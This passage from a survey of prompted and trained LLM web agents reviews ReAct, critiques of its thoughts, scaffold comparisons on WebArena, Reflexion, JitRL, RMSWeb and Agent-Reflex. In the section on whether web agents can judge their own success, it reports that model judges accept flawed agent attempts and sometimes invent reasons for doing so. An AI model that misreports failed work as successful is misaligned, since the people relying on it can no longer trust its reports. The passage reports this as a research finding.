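| Invented reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| **Wrong answers** | | |
| Faulty reasoning, including loops | 47% | 16% |
| Search found nothing useful | 23% | – |
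| Invented reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer, worded differently from the reference | 29% | 28% |

Searching almost eliminated invented facts but created new problems. ReAct often got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspect this happened because the model always chose the most probable next word, which makes it likely to do the same thing again in a similar context. Empty or uninformative searches caused almost a quarter of the failures, because the model had trouble trying a different approach after one.

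Some correct answers were also lucky. When asked whether the board game San Marco or About Time came out first, the agent found a district of Venice and a 2013 film instead of the games. It concluded that San Marco came first, which matched the reference answer.

Since the two methods fail in different ways, Yao and colleagues combined them. In one version, the scaffold runs ReAct first. If ReAct has no answer after a fixed number of steps, the model answers by chain of thought 21 times and the scaffold takes the most common answer. This raised HotpotQA accuracy to 35.1%. In the other version, the model starts with chain-of-thought samples, and the scaffold switches to ReAct if no answer makes up at least half of them. This version gave the best FEVER result, 64.6%.

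The best trained systems of the time scored 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER. They were specialised for these datasets and didn't have to use such a weak search tool, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to ReAct. Still, prompting lost badly to training on these two tests, though it won on WebShop and ALFWorld in the same paper.

### A large model against small ones

The victories over trained agents are also harder to interpret than they look, because two things changed at once. The prompted agent used PaLM, with 540 billion weights, and the trained agents used far smaller models. Yao and colleagues did not train PaLM-540B on the 1,012 human shopping trajectories, which would have shown what the same model gains from training. (They did fine-tune smaller versions of PaLM on HotpotQA, which a later section discusses.)

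On WebShop, the acting-only agent (PaLM with one example and no thoughts) already matched the trained agents, at about 30%. Adding thoughts raised the result by ten points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that thoughts helped PaLM, but much weaker evidence that prompting is better than training.

The choice of baseline also matters on ALFWorld. In a footnote, Yao and colleagues mention that other researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2, a small predecessor of GPT-3, on only 3,553 tasks and done much better than BUTLER. They left this model out of the comparison because the researchers had trained it on all six task types together, while BUTLER and ReAct had separate training or prompts for each type. This is a reasonable rule for a controlled comparison, but it means that the trained agent ReAct beat wasn't the strongest available.

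Prompting also benefits from earlier training. With the best ALFWorld prompt, a version of GPT-3 succeeded in 78.4% of games and PaLM in 70.9%. Yao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have done better because OpenAI had fine-tuned it to follow instructions.

### Do the thoughts matter?

The most direct challenge to ReAct is *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, in which Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) changed only the examples in the ALFWorld prompt. They argued that if thoughts work for the reasons given in the 2022 ReAct paper, then moving the thoughts or emptying them of content should hurt performance, while small changes to the examples should not.

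They made three kinds of change. Some altered where the thoughts appear, for example by gathering them into one long thought at the start of each example. Others altered the content of the thoughts, as in the placebo version, which replaced the useful thoughts with stock advice such as "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step". The rest made the examples less like the task, either by replacing names with synonyms ("spraybottle" became "aerosolbottle" and "cabinet" became "cupboard") or by taking examples from a different type of task.

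The peer-reviewed version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added WebShop and an acting-only agent. The table gives its main ALFWorld results as percentages of tasks completed.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting only | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
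| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms in the examples | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Three of the four models did better with the thoughts gathered at the start than with ReAct's interleaving, and two did better with no thoughts at all. When both examples came from another type of task, every model's success rate fell below 7%, although the tasks share most of their actions. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when Bhambri and colleagues gave it examples of placing one object and asked it to place two. They conclude that the gains attributed to reasoning come from close similarity between the examples and the task, which lets the model retrieve and adapt a solution from its prompt.

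The evidence for dependence on the examples is strong, because the effect is large and appears in all four models. This matters in practice because someone has to write suitable examples for every type of task. But the effect also appears without interleaved thoughts. With all the thoughts at the start, GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 46.6% to 10.4% when both examples came from another type of task, so the problem may lie in learning from examples in general.

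The original WebShop result also suggests that performance does not depend entirely on how similar the example is to the task. Yao and colleagues used one deodorant purchase as the example for 500 instructions about many kinds of products. The agent generalised from one product to another, though every task was still a purchase.

The claim that the content of thoughts hardly matters has weaker support. The results fit better with the view that content matters where thoughts help at all. ReAct beat acting alone in only two of the models, GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude 3 Opus, and placebo thoughts brought both models' scores below those for acting alone. Claude's score dropped from 56.6% to 30.0%, which is too large a difference to put down to chance even with 60 tasks. Placebos did no harm in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but real thoughts didn't help those models either. This reading also fits the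 result Yao and colleagues got in 2022 when they restricted PaLM's thoughts.

GPT-4's result is the most striking: it scored 70.0% with acting only and 26.7% with ReAct. The sample was again 60 tasks, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. (Bhambri and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals are about as wide as one would expect from 100 tasks, so they are somewhat too narrow for GPT-4 and Claude.) Something in the ReAct prompt clearly interfered with GPT-4. Its ReAct score rose to 60% when it was shown examples with failed actions, and to 53.3% when it was shown the shortest possible solutions.

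One ReAct transcript gives an example of such interference. The agent has found a pencil and needs to put it on a shelf. It writes that the first shelf is empty "so I need to find another shelf", then rejects the second because it already has a mug on it. It continues this way until it fails. An agent that wrote all its thoughts at the start completed the same task. An agent that only acted would not have written the reasoning that led this one to reject an empty shelf.

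Formatting may be part of the trouble. ALFWorld accepts only commands in a precise form, and GPT-4o scored zero with every prompt because it wrapped its commands in explanations that the game couldn't parse. To keep conditions the same for all models, Bhambri and colleagues decided against writing a more tolerant parser, so the test partly measures whether a chat model can imitate a terse transcript.

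The WebShop results are more doubtful. No model exceeded 8% with any prompt, whereas PaLM had reached 40%. Bhambri and colleagues attribute this to their random choice of instructions, which may have removed a similarity between the example and the tests. However, a simple rule from *WebShop*, buying the first search result, succeeded 9.6% of the time on that benchmark's own test. Since every model did worse than that, the most likely explanation is a fault in the interface or the prompt. GPT-4 scored 8% with acting only and 4% with ReAct, but on 50 instructions that is four successful purchases against two, which is little evidence about whether reasoning helps or hurts.

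### Thoughts in models that already reason

None of the models in the critique had been trained to reason at length before answering, as some models now are. Developers produce this behaviour mostly by reinforcement learning, and the resulting models reason before they act without example thoughts in the prompt. This changes ReAct's place in the dispute between prompting and training, because writing out reasoning before acting began as a prompting technique and developers now train much of that behaviour into models. Some developers also use records of thoughts and actions as training data.

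A prompt that asks such a model for thoughts may therefore add little, or may even interfere, as it did with GPT-4. Testing this would require running the same model on the same web tasks with its built-in reasoning on and off, each with and without prompted thoughts. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) makes part of this comparison by running the same models with their thinking mode off and on, but it uses classical planning problems and no browser. The worked examples also change between its two conditions. They contain only questions and answers when thinking is off, and also include step-by-step reasoning when it is on. A difference in results could therefore come from the built-in reasoning, the reasoning in the examples, or both.

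Two findings still give reason to expect some kind of written reasoning to help web agents. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment, reasoning at length largely protected models from the effects of their own earlier errors. Reasoning also affects how much of a page a model can use. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) found that the best way to present a page depends on the model's ability and on how many tokens it may spend thinking.

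### How far prompting can go with the same model

ReAct changed one part of the scaffold, but later developers changed nearly all of it, so their results give a better idea of what prompting can achieve with fixed weights. In *WebUncertainty*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran six scaffolds on WebArena, all with the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The model is old, but holding it constant isolates the effect of the scaffold. They also tested the scaffolds on 129 tasks from WebVoyager.

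| Scaffold | Main idea | WebArena | WebVoyager subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | A planner hands subtasks to a browsing agent | 13.9% | 59.7% |
| The benchmark's own agent, reproduced | Basic prompting | 16.5% | 50.4% |
| Browser Use | General-purpose browser control | 16.9% | 51.9% |
| WebPilot | Tree search over actions | 37.6% | 62.0% |
| AgentOccam | Simpler pages and actions | 43.1% | 64.3% |
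| WebUncertainty | Adaptive planning and tree search | 46.9% | 65.9% |

On WebArena, the best scaffold completed more than three times as many tasks as the worst with the same model weights. This effect is much larger than the ten points that thoughts added on WebShop. With another model, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, scaffolds completed between 14.2% and 40.1% of tasks, and those tested with both models ranked in the same order.

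AgentOccam is the most informative of them because it changes so little. *AgentOccam* (2024) describes a scaffold with no extra modules, model calls or worked examples. It only changes what the model sees and what it can do, on the theory that a model trained mostly on static text will cope better with pages and actions that resemble such text. In ReAct's notation, it changes the observations o and the action set A, while ReAct added L to that set. Because it uses no examples, it also avoids the weakness that Verma and colleagues had found. AgentOccam scored 26.6 points more than the basic WebArena agent, closing most of the gap to the top of the table.

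WebPilot and WebUncertainty instead change how the scaffold chooses an action. A basic agent carries out the first action the model proposes, whereas these two use Monte Carlo tree search, in which the scaffold considers several actions, estimates where each one leads, and explores the promising ones further. Like WebGPT's best-of-n sampling, this uses extra computation during the task to get better results from the same model.

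WebUncertainty starts by having the model rate its uncertainty about the task from 0 to 1. If the rating is low, the model writes a complete plan and the scaffold takes the first subgoal from it. If it is high, the model chooses only the next subgoal, since a long plan for an unfamiliar site would soon be out of date. For each subgoal, the model then proposes K actions with confidence scores q₁, …, q_K. From these the scaffold computes

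- the average confidence, E = (q₁ + … + q_K)/K
- each action's share of the total, pᵢ = qᵢ/(q₁ + … + q_K)
- how evenly the shares are spread, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln K, which runs from 0 to 1

Zhang and colleagues use 1 − E as a measure of ignorance and H × E as a measure of ambiguity. Two candidates that both have a confidence of 0.9 give an ignorance of 0.1 and an ambiguity of 0.9, so there seem to be two good options. Two candidates at 0.2 give an ignorance of 0.8 and an ambiguity of 0.2, so the choice seems to be a guess. If the action then looks unsuccessful, the scaffold tries another candidate from the same page after an ambiguous choice, but penalises the branch and backs up after a guess.

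The ignorance measure gives nearly the same rating to a model that is sure of a single action as to one that is guessing. If the model gives one action a confidence of 0.9 and four others 0.1 each, the average is 0.26 and the ignorance is 0.74. The rating affects the penalty only after an action has scored badly, which limits the effect of this flaw. In tests with Qwen-Max, removing the uncertainty measures from the search lowered scores by 3.4 points on WebArena and 9.3 on the WebVoyager subset, so they seem useful despite it.

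The lead over AgentOccam is less certain. On the WebVoyager subset, the difference between 65.9% and 64.3% is two tasks. On WebArena, the lead is about 31 tasks out of 812, which could still be partly luck. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure with Qwen-Max on the WebVoyager subset, 63.6%, is also the highest among the range of settings they report. Some other settings did no better than AgentOccam. A developer who tuned the settings on separate tasks would probably see a smaller advantage.

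Search is also slow. On the WebVoyager subset with Qwen-Max, WebPilot averaged 804 seconds per task, WebUncertainty 351 and AgentOccam 307. WebPilot took more than twice as long as AgentOccam and completed fewer tasks.

Extra structure doesn't always help. Agent-E has a planner that divides a task into subtasks and passes them one at a time to a second component, which operates the browser. *Agent-E* (2024) reports a 73.2% success rate on WebVoyager, the best at the time. In the 2026 comparison, the agent did reasonably well on the WebVoyager subset but came last on WebArena, below the basic agent. A scaffold that ranks well on one set of websites may therefore rank poorly on another.

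No scaffold did well on the WebArena tasks that involve more than one website, such as finding information on one and using it on another. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on these ranged from 12.5% to 18.8%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 48 tasks, in which case the best scaffold completed nine and the worst six. On the forum tasks, by contrast, success rose from 20.8% with Agent-E to 67.0% with WebUncertainty.

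The best scaffold for one model may also be wrong for the next. Enomoto and colleagues found that weaker models do better with compact accessibility trees, while stronger models do better with full HTML. Simplifying pages seems to have helped AgentOccam, but a developer who did the same for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 might have to undo that work for a stronger model. Similarly, the ReAct prompt that helped PaLM made GPT-4 perform worse.

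## The case for learning from failure in words: Reflexion

A ReAct agent that fails a task and starts again reads the same prompt as before, so it often makes the same mistake. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had the agent write down what went wrong and read its notes before the next attempt, without changing the model's weights. The group included Shunyu Yao, ReAct's first author. Shinn and colleagues offer the method as an alternative to reinforcement learning, which can also learn from failure but needs many attempts and expensive training.

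### The loop

Reflexion divides the work among an actor, an evaluator and a reflection model. The last is always a language model with its own prompt.

1. The actor attempts the task. For tasks with many steps, it is a ReAct agent.
2. The evaluator scores the attempt. It can be a program that compares an answer with a reference, a handwritten rule or another language model.
3. If the attempt failed, the reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a short lesson.
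4. The scaffold stores the lesson, resets the environment and lets the actor try again with the stored lessons in its prompt.

The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of tries. The memory usually holds only the latest one to three lessons, because models in 2023 could read only a limited amount of text at once.

In the earlier notation, the policy becomes π_θ(a | c, m), where m is the memory, and Reflexion improves it by changing only m.

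### A mug and a desk lamp

Shinn and colleagues illustrate the loop with a task from ALFWorld, the text-based household game, in which the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent searches the drawers and then goes to desk 1, which holds both a mug and a lamp. It picks up the mug but writes that it must now find a lamp, and it leaves for desk 2, which has none. There it writes that it has found a lamp and twice tries to use it. Nothing happens either time, and the attempt fails.

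The reflection model then writes that the agent should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that the next attempt should start there. On the second attempt the agent goes to desk 1, takes the mug and turns on the lamp, which completes the task.

The lesson worked, but its diagnosis was doubtful. The agent had failed because it overlooked the lamp and walked away, not because it searched in the wrong order, since both objects were on the same desk. On the second attempt it ignored the advice about order and took the mug first. The useful part of the note was the lamp's location, which still applied because the game had put everything back in the same place.

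### Why words might teach more than a score

A result of "failed" doesn't show which of the agent's 30 actions was wrong. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Simple reinforcement learning makes every action in the failed attempt a little less likely, including the good ones, so it needs many attempts to separate good actions from bad. In a sentence, a model can name one action, explain why it was a mistake and suggest a replacement. Shinn and colleagues compare such a sentence to a gradient, the quantity a training algorithm uses to determine which way to change the weights.

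However, the sentence contains no new evidence from the environment. The reflection model generates it from the trajectory and the score, and can identify the wrong step as the cause of the failure, as it did with the mug. So the advantage of feedback in words depends on how well the model diagnoses its own failures.

One experiment separates the effect of reflecting on a failed attempt from that of simply remembering it. Shinn and colleagues gave a model 100 HotpotQA questions together with the relevant Wikipedia text. In one version, the model could reread its previous attempt before trying again. In another, it also wrote a reflection, which added 8 percentage points to the gain from rereading.

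### Results over repeated attempts

On ALFWorld, Shinn and colleagues ran a ReAct agent based on GPT-3 on 134 tasks. The game signals when a task is complete, so the agent never mistook a failure for a success. They ended an attempt and counted it as failed if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. With Reflexion, the agent completed 130 tasks, about 97%, over 12 rounds of retries. Without reflections, the same agent stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished 22 percentage points lower.

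The 97% is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once, not its success rate on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeded a quarter of the time would solve 1 − 0.75¹² ≈ 97% of tasks within 12 tries. Retries alone do not explain the result, because the agent without reflections had them too. But a user who needs a task done once cares about the first attempt, which Reflexion does not improve unless the agent already has lessons from other tasks.

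The 22-point lead may also slightly overstate the method's benefit. The agent without reflections reached about 75% after all its retries, whereas Yao and colleagues had reported 78.4% for a version of GPT-3 on its first attempt, with their best prompt. The two experiments may have used different versions of the model, and the 30-action limit probably stopped some slow attempts that would have succeeded.

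The HotpotQA results also come from repeated attempts. The agents retried each failed question until they had failed it three times in a row.

| Model | ReAct | ReAct with Reflexion | Reasoning over supplied text | The same with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 30% | 55% | 60% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26% | 38% | 57% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 39% | 51% | 68% | 80% |

The gains are large, and agents that retried without reflecting never solved a question they had failed the first time. But between attempts, a program checked whether the agent's answer exactly matched the reference answer and gave the agent the result. This feedback is valuable, and a user with a real question can't supply it. Some questions, such as which of two board games came out first, have only two plausible answers, so learning that one is wrong reveals the right one.

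### Failure in an online shop

Shinn and colleagues ran only one test in which the agent had to operate a website, and Reflexion failed it. They gave a ReAct agent 100 shopping requests from WebShop, the simulated shop, and let it reflect after each failed purchase. They stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving. Its reflections were not helpful, and it had not significantly outperformed ReAct alone. With 100 tasks, a gain of a few points could go unnoticed, but a gain as large as the one in ALFWorld would probably have been visible.

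Shinn and colleagues attribute the failure to the amount of exploration that shopping requires. In ALFWorld, the agent's observations show what it can do next. In the shop, it must come up with a search query, and an ambiguous query may return the wrong results. HotpotQA also requires searching, but Wikipedia's content is more varied and can be searched with less precise queries. They conclude that Reflexion can get stuck on a poor strategy when escaping it would take very different behaviour.

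The mug example suggests another reason. When the agent fails to find an object in a room, it learns something useful, because the room has few places to look and the objects will be in the same places next time. But a failed purchase rules out only one of 1.18 million products and gives little information about where to find the right one. The reflection model can then only guess at a better query, which the actor could do just as well without it.

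This result matters more for web agents than the 97% on ALFWorld does. Later experiments on other websites found gains from reflection, but the evidence from 2023 supports it mainly where a failed attempt reveals the missing fact and the environment signals success.

### Who says that the agent failed?

The programming experiments show how much Reflexion depends on the evaluator. The agent wrote its own tests for each program, ran them and reflected on any failures. Shinn and colleagues then ran the agent with GPT-4 on 50 difficult Rust problems, removing the tests, the reflections or both.

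| Self-written tests | Written reflections | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Without tests, reflection made the agent worse. It could not detect when a program was already correct, so it kept revising and broke some programs that worked. Tests without reflection made no difference, because the agent found errors but its repairs did not fix them. The agent improved only when it used both. Each difference of 8 points represents four problems, so the exact ranking could be due to chance, but the pattern is plausible.

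Poor tests can also undo the benefit. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, 1.4% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, another Python set, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. A false pass does more harm here than a false failure because it ends the loop, whereas after a false failure the agent can still notice that the test was wrong and keep its program.

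The model also needs to be good enough to use the feedback. StarChat-beta, a much weaker open model, solved 26% of the HumanEval problems with or without Reflexion, averaged over eight runs. Shinn and colleagues conclude that only stronger models can correct themselves in this way.

### Can web agents judge their own success?

Websites rarely show whether an agent has completed the user's task. A shop's confirmation page shows that an order went through, but not whether it was what the customer wanted. Without a person to check, a model usually has to judge the attempt, and models are too lenient. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, tested more than 13 families of multimodal models as judges of agents' attempts on websites, on desktop computers and in robotics. The models tended to accept flawed attempts and sometimes invented reasons for doing so. In the worst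 cases, they caught only half of the failures. Neither more computation nor any of more than 28 scoring setups removed the bias. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) reports the same leniency when a language model estimates agents' success rates on web benchmarks.

This limits how much Reflexion can help. Suppose an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks and its evaluator detects half of the 60 failures. The other 30 count as successes, so the agent never retries them. Even if its lessons made every retry succeed, the agent would complete only 70 tasks. False failures cause a different problem on the web than in programming, because a live website does not reset between attempts. An agent that wrongly believes its order failed may place it again.

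Andrade and colleagues improved the judges by splitting the judgment into two steps. The model first sees only the task and the starting page, and describes what a good attempt would look like. It then judges the agent's attempt against that description. Writing the standard first makes the model less likely to adapt it to whatever the agent did. This change raised the share of failures detected by up to 25 percentage points. Reflexion-style retries guided by the improved judge raised task success by up to 10 points on VisualWebArena, a version of WebArena whose tasks involve images.

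Agents also learn poorly from failed actions within a single attempt. In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks, then changed some buttons so that a single click only selected them and a double click activated them. Eight models from 2025 passed an average of 54% of the checkpoints on the normal sites and 26% on the altered ones. Computer science students passed every checkpoint on both versions and needed less than one extra step per task on average.

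In another version, a message on the page explained the double click. This is about as good as a written lesson can be, yet the average rose only to 31%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gained about 10 points, while the weakest model gained almost nothing. The models may have overlooked the message among the rest of the page, whereas a Reflexion note in the prompt would be more prominent. Still, having the right advice in the context does not guarantee that the agent will follow it.

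### Keeping scores instead of sentences

*Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps Reflexion's fixed weights and memory of past attempts, but stores numbers instead of advice. Its method, JitRL, directly changes the probabilities of the model's next actions.

After each attempt, a language model reads the whole trajectory and scores every action from −3 (clearly harmful) to +3 (clearly useful). The scaffold stores the state, the action and its return G, which is the action's score plus the discounted scores of later actions. On WebArena the discount factor is 0.1, so the next action's score counts for a tenth and the one after that for a hundredth. To recognise similar pages, the scaffold replaces details such as customer numbers in the web address with placeholders. It also records relevant actions, such as filters the agent has set.

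At each new step, the model proposes a few actions and gives each a score z, called a logit, which determines its probability. The scaffold retrieves up to ten similar moments from memory and computes

- the average return of all of them, V
- the average return of those in which the agent took action a, Q(a)
- the advantage of a, A(a) = Q(a) − V.

It then adjusts each score to z′(a) = z(a) + βA(a), where β sets how much the memory counts. Actions that did better than average on similar pages become more likely. To encourage exploration, the scaffold occasionally gives a bonus to an action that has never been tried on such pages.

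In one example, the agent has to find customer reviews in a shop's administration pages. The reviews are under the Marketing menu, but the model initially gives Catalog a slightly higher score, 0.90 against 0.70. The memory adjustment changes the scores to 0.40 for Catalog and 1.40 for Marketing. If these were the only two options, the probability of choosing Marketing would rise from 45% to 73%.

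Li and colleagues prove that this adjustment is the best possible one for maximising the expected advantage minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. WebGPT used the same kind of penalty during training. But the proof takes the advantages as given. If the language model that scores the actions misjudges them, JitRL will make the wrong actions more likely, so it depends on its evaluator just as Reflexion does.

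Li and colleagues compared several kinds of memory on WebArena, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash and five consecutive attempts per task.

| What the agent keeps | Average of five attempts | Fifth attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.6% | 36.3% |
| Full transcripts of earlier attempts | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Written reflections (Reflexion) | 41.1% | 42.1% |
| Scored actions (JitRL) | 47.0% | 51.4% |

The last column gives the success rate on the fifth attempt alone, a stricter measure than the cumulative count from 2023. Reflexion raised the success rate by about 6 points, no more than keeping the transcripts did. Reflections no longer had the advantage over rereading that they had in 2023, perhaps because newer models can process much longer texts and infer lessons from them without written reflections. On WebArena's shopping site, Reflexion raised the average from 24.1% to 30.8%, although it had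 earlier failed on WebShop. On the map site, misleading reflections slightly lowered the agent's performance.

Li and colleagues also tested a version that put the same retrieved experience into the prompt as text, without adjusting the scores. It averaged 48.4% on the administration site and 54.6% on the forum, against 52.3% and 57.6% for the full method. This suggests that adjusting the scores directly may have more effect on the agent's choices than adding text to the prompt, even though text can hold more information than a number.

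Lessons also carried over between tasks. When agents could use only memories from other tasks, Reflexion raised success on the administration site from 37.0% to 46.7%, and JitRL raised it to 48.4%. Carrying lessons to new tasks is more useful in practice than repeating one task, since an agent could start a new task on a familiar site with lessons already in memory. On the code repository, however, Reflexion's lessons from other tasks lowered success from 37.3% to 34.8%.

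### Memory against training: JitRL and WebRL

Li and colleagues' main claim against training is that JitRL outperforms WebRL, a web agent trained by reinforcement learning. JitRL scored 60.0% and WebRL 46.1% on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks. But the agents differed in more than their learning method. JitRL used Gemini 2.5 Flash, while WebRL used an older model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. JitRL's figure is for its final attempt, after it had practised on the test tasks, whereas WebRL had trained only on other tasks. JitRL also received a score for every action, while WebRL had learned from a single judgment of each attempt.

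Li and colleagues report two fairer comparisons in the appendix, and they point in opposite directions.

| Model for JitRL | Model for WebRL | Practice on the test tasks | JitRL | WebRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B | JitRL only | 60.0% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Neither | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Both, five attempts per task | 33.0% | 27.3% |

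WebRL scores higher when both methods use the same large model and the same training tasks, but JitRL scores higher when both use the same small model and only five attempts at each task. Each margin is 5 to 6 points, or about nine tasks, which is roughly one standard error and could be due to chance. The direction of each difference is plausible, because reinforcement learning needs a lot of experience to change the weights reliably, while an agent with a memory can use a single attempt immediately.

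The comparison without practice is better evidence of the value of memory than the headline result. The untrained 70B model completed 12.7% of the tasks. With JitRL's memory of other tasks, it completed 40.9%, a gain about 84% as large as the one WebRL achieved by training. Some of JitRL's gain may come from its scaffold, which makes the model propose several actions and give reasons for each.

Li and colleagues put the cost at about $200 for JitRL and $9,900 for WebRL. For a developer with one website and a few hundred tasks, that difference probably matters more than 5 points of accuracy. But WebRL's figure covers training, which happens once, while JitRL has to retrieve memories and compare several candidate actions for as long as it runs. An agent that handles millions of tasks could recover the training cost, especially if training allows it to use a smaller model.

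### Training on the corrected attempts

Reflection can also help produce training data. An agent reflects and retries until it succeeds, and the developer then trains a model on the successful attempt. The trained model doesn't need the notes or an evaluator when someone uses it.

*Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama 2 models. On ALFWorld, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 8.9% of unfamiliar tasks when prompted. Training it on its own successful attempts raised this to 37.3%. Adding failed attempts that a second model had successfully corrected to the training data raised it by another 14.1 percentage points. Llama 2 was too weak to do well from a prompt, but it still benefited from training on corrected attempts.

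*RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at Microsoft, applied the idea to live websites. GPT-5.1 attempted tasks based on real search queries. After each attempt, a language model wrote a guide of up to 4,000 characters with facts about the website, pitfalls and ways to verify the result. GPT-5.1 read the guide at every step of its next attempt. The process stopped after two successes or five rounds. Liu and colleagues then deleted the guides and trained smaller models on the successful attempts alone.

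Reflection made data collection more productive. Among more than 1,500 tasks that GPT-5.1 had failed at first, 33.6% yielded two successful attempts by the fifth round, compared with 20.9% without reflection. The successful attempts were also shorter, averaging 13.7 steps instead of 16.2.

The teacher's reflection mostly affected the trained agent's speed. The table compares two versions of a model with 8 billion weights that differ only in whether the teacher reflected while collecting the data. WebTailBench is a set of 609 complex tasks on live sites. The step counts cover only successful attempts.

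| Benchmark | Success without reflection | Success with reflection | Steps without | Steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 83.3% | 82.7% | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 60.8% | 59.4% | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| WebTailBench | 50.1% | 55.4% | 18.5 | 14.8 |

The agent took 13% to 20% fewer steps but was more accurate on only one of the three benchmarks. The training mattered far more than the reflections. On Online-Mind2Web, for example, the untrained model completed 36.6% of the tasks.

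RMSWeb also learns from failure without written lessons. Liu and colleagues compared successful attempts with failed or slow ones at the same task, and looked for the last point where two attempts reached a similar page but took different actions. In one case, both attempts reached a blocked page of search results, and the agent then went straight to the city's official website in the successful attempt but searched again in the other. They used the successful action as the target for reinforcement learning. The comparisons produced about 4,500 decisions that had plausibly made the difference, which solved part of the credit assignment problem.

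During training, the model proposes eight actions for each of these pages, and each action scores 1, 0.7, 0.3 or 0 depending on how closely it matches the successful one. Ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind rewards actions that score above the group's average, even if all eight are wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the actions this way only if at least one is essentially right and the scores differ enough. Otherwise they usually train the model to imitate the successful action.

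This stage raised the 8B model's success to 86.4% on WebVoyager, 66.4% on Online-Mind2Web and 57.7% on WebTailBench. Reinforcement learning on all the collected steps gave 84.4%, 60.8% and 53.0%, so choosing the decisive moments accounted for much of the improvement. Unlike Reflexion, the method rewards only actions that resemble the recorded success, so a different but equally good solution earns no reward.

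### Training an agent to recover by itself

RMSWeb trains on clean successes, so its training data contains few examples of an agent noticing a mistake and recovering. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains for recovery directly. Its agent calls software tools, such as a booking service or a database, rather than operating a browser, so the results apply to web agents only by analogy.

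They built 557 simulated services and made about a fifth of the tool responses fail, using error types collected from real systems. Nine models attempted tasks in these services. A stronger model then compared successes with failures at the same task and extracted 1,170 reusable lessons about how to recover.

Dong and colleagues used the lessons to create three kinds of training example with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The model continued from just before its first mistake with the lesson in its prompt, restarted the whole task with the lesson in its prompt, or received the lesson as a correction from a simulated user. They kept only the attempts that a program verified as successful. In the first two cases, they also removed the lesson from the prompt, so the model learned to act as if it had read the lesson even when it hadn't.

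A final stage of reinforcement learning used the lessons again. The model attempted a task without the lesson, then calculated how likely it would have been to write each word of that attempt with the lesson in its prompt. Training gave more weight to the words that the lesson made more likely, so the model without the lesson in effect learned from the model with it.

The trained model averaged 58.6 over five benchmarks, compared with 44.7 for Qwen3-8B with Reflexion and 40.2 for Qwen3-8B alone. Reflexion helped overall, but it lowered the score from 11.4 to 6.8 on VitaBench, which has long tasks involving deliveries, shops and travel. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the model writing the critique of its own failure, so the critique relies on the same mistaken assumptions. If a tool returns a plausible but false answer, nothing in the context contradicts it, and the critique tends to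 repeat the failed plan.

The 14-point lead over Reflexion overstates what training on reflection adds, because Agent-Reflex also had 54,000 training trajectories and reinforcement learning. EnvScaler and Agent-World, two agents trained from the same model without the reflective data, are closer comparisons. They averaged 50.9 and 53.6, which leaves Agent-Reflex a lead of 5 to 8 points. Removing individual types of reflective example also lowered performance when Dong and colleagues disrupted the tools or the user's messages. On one of these tests, leaving out the examples that continue from a mistake reduced the score from 45.9 to 41.3.

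Agent-Reflex also gives up part of Reflexion's original idea, in which the agent learns from its own account of what went wrong. Instead, a stronger model writes the lessons, using successful attempts for comparison, and a program checks whether they work. This makes the method much less dependent on self-judgment, but it requires a stronger model and tasks whose outcomes a program can verify. Many tasks on live websites have no such check.

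## The case for letting the agent see the page: SeeAct and visual grounding

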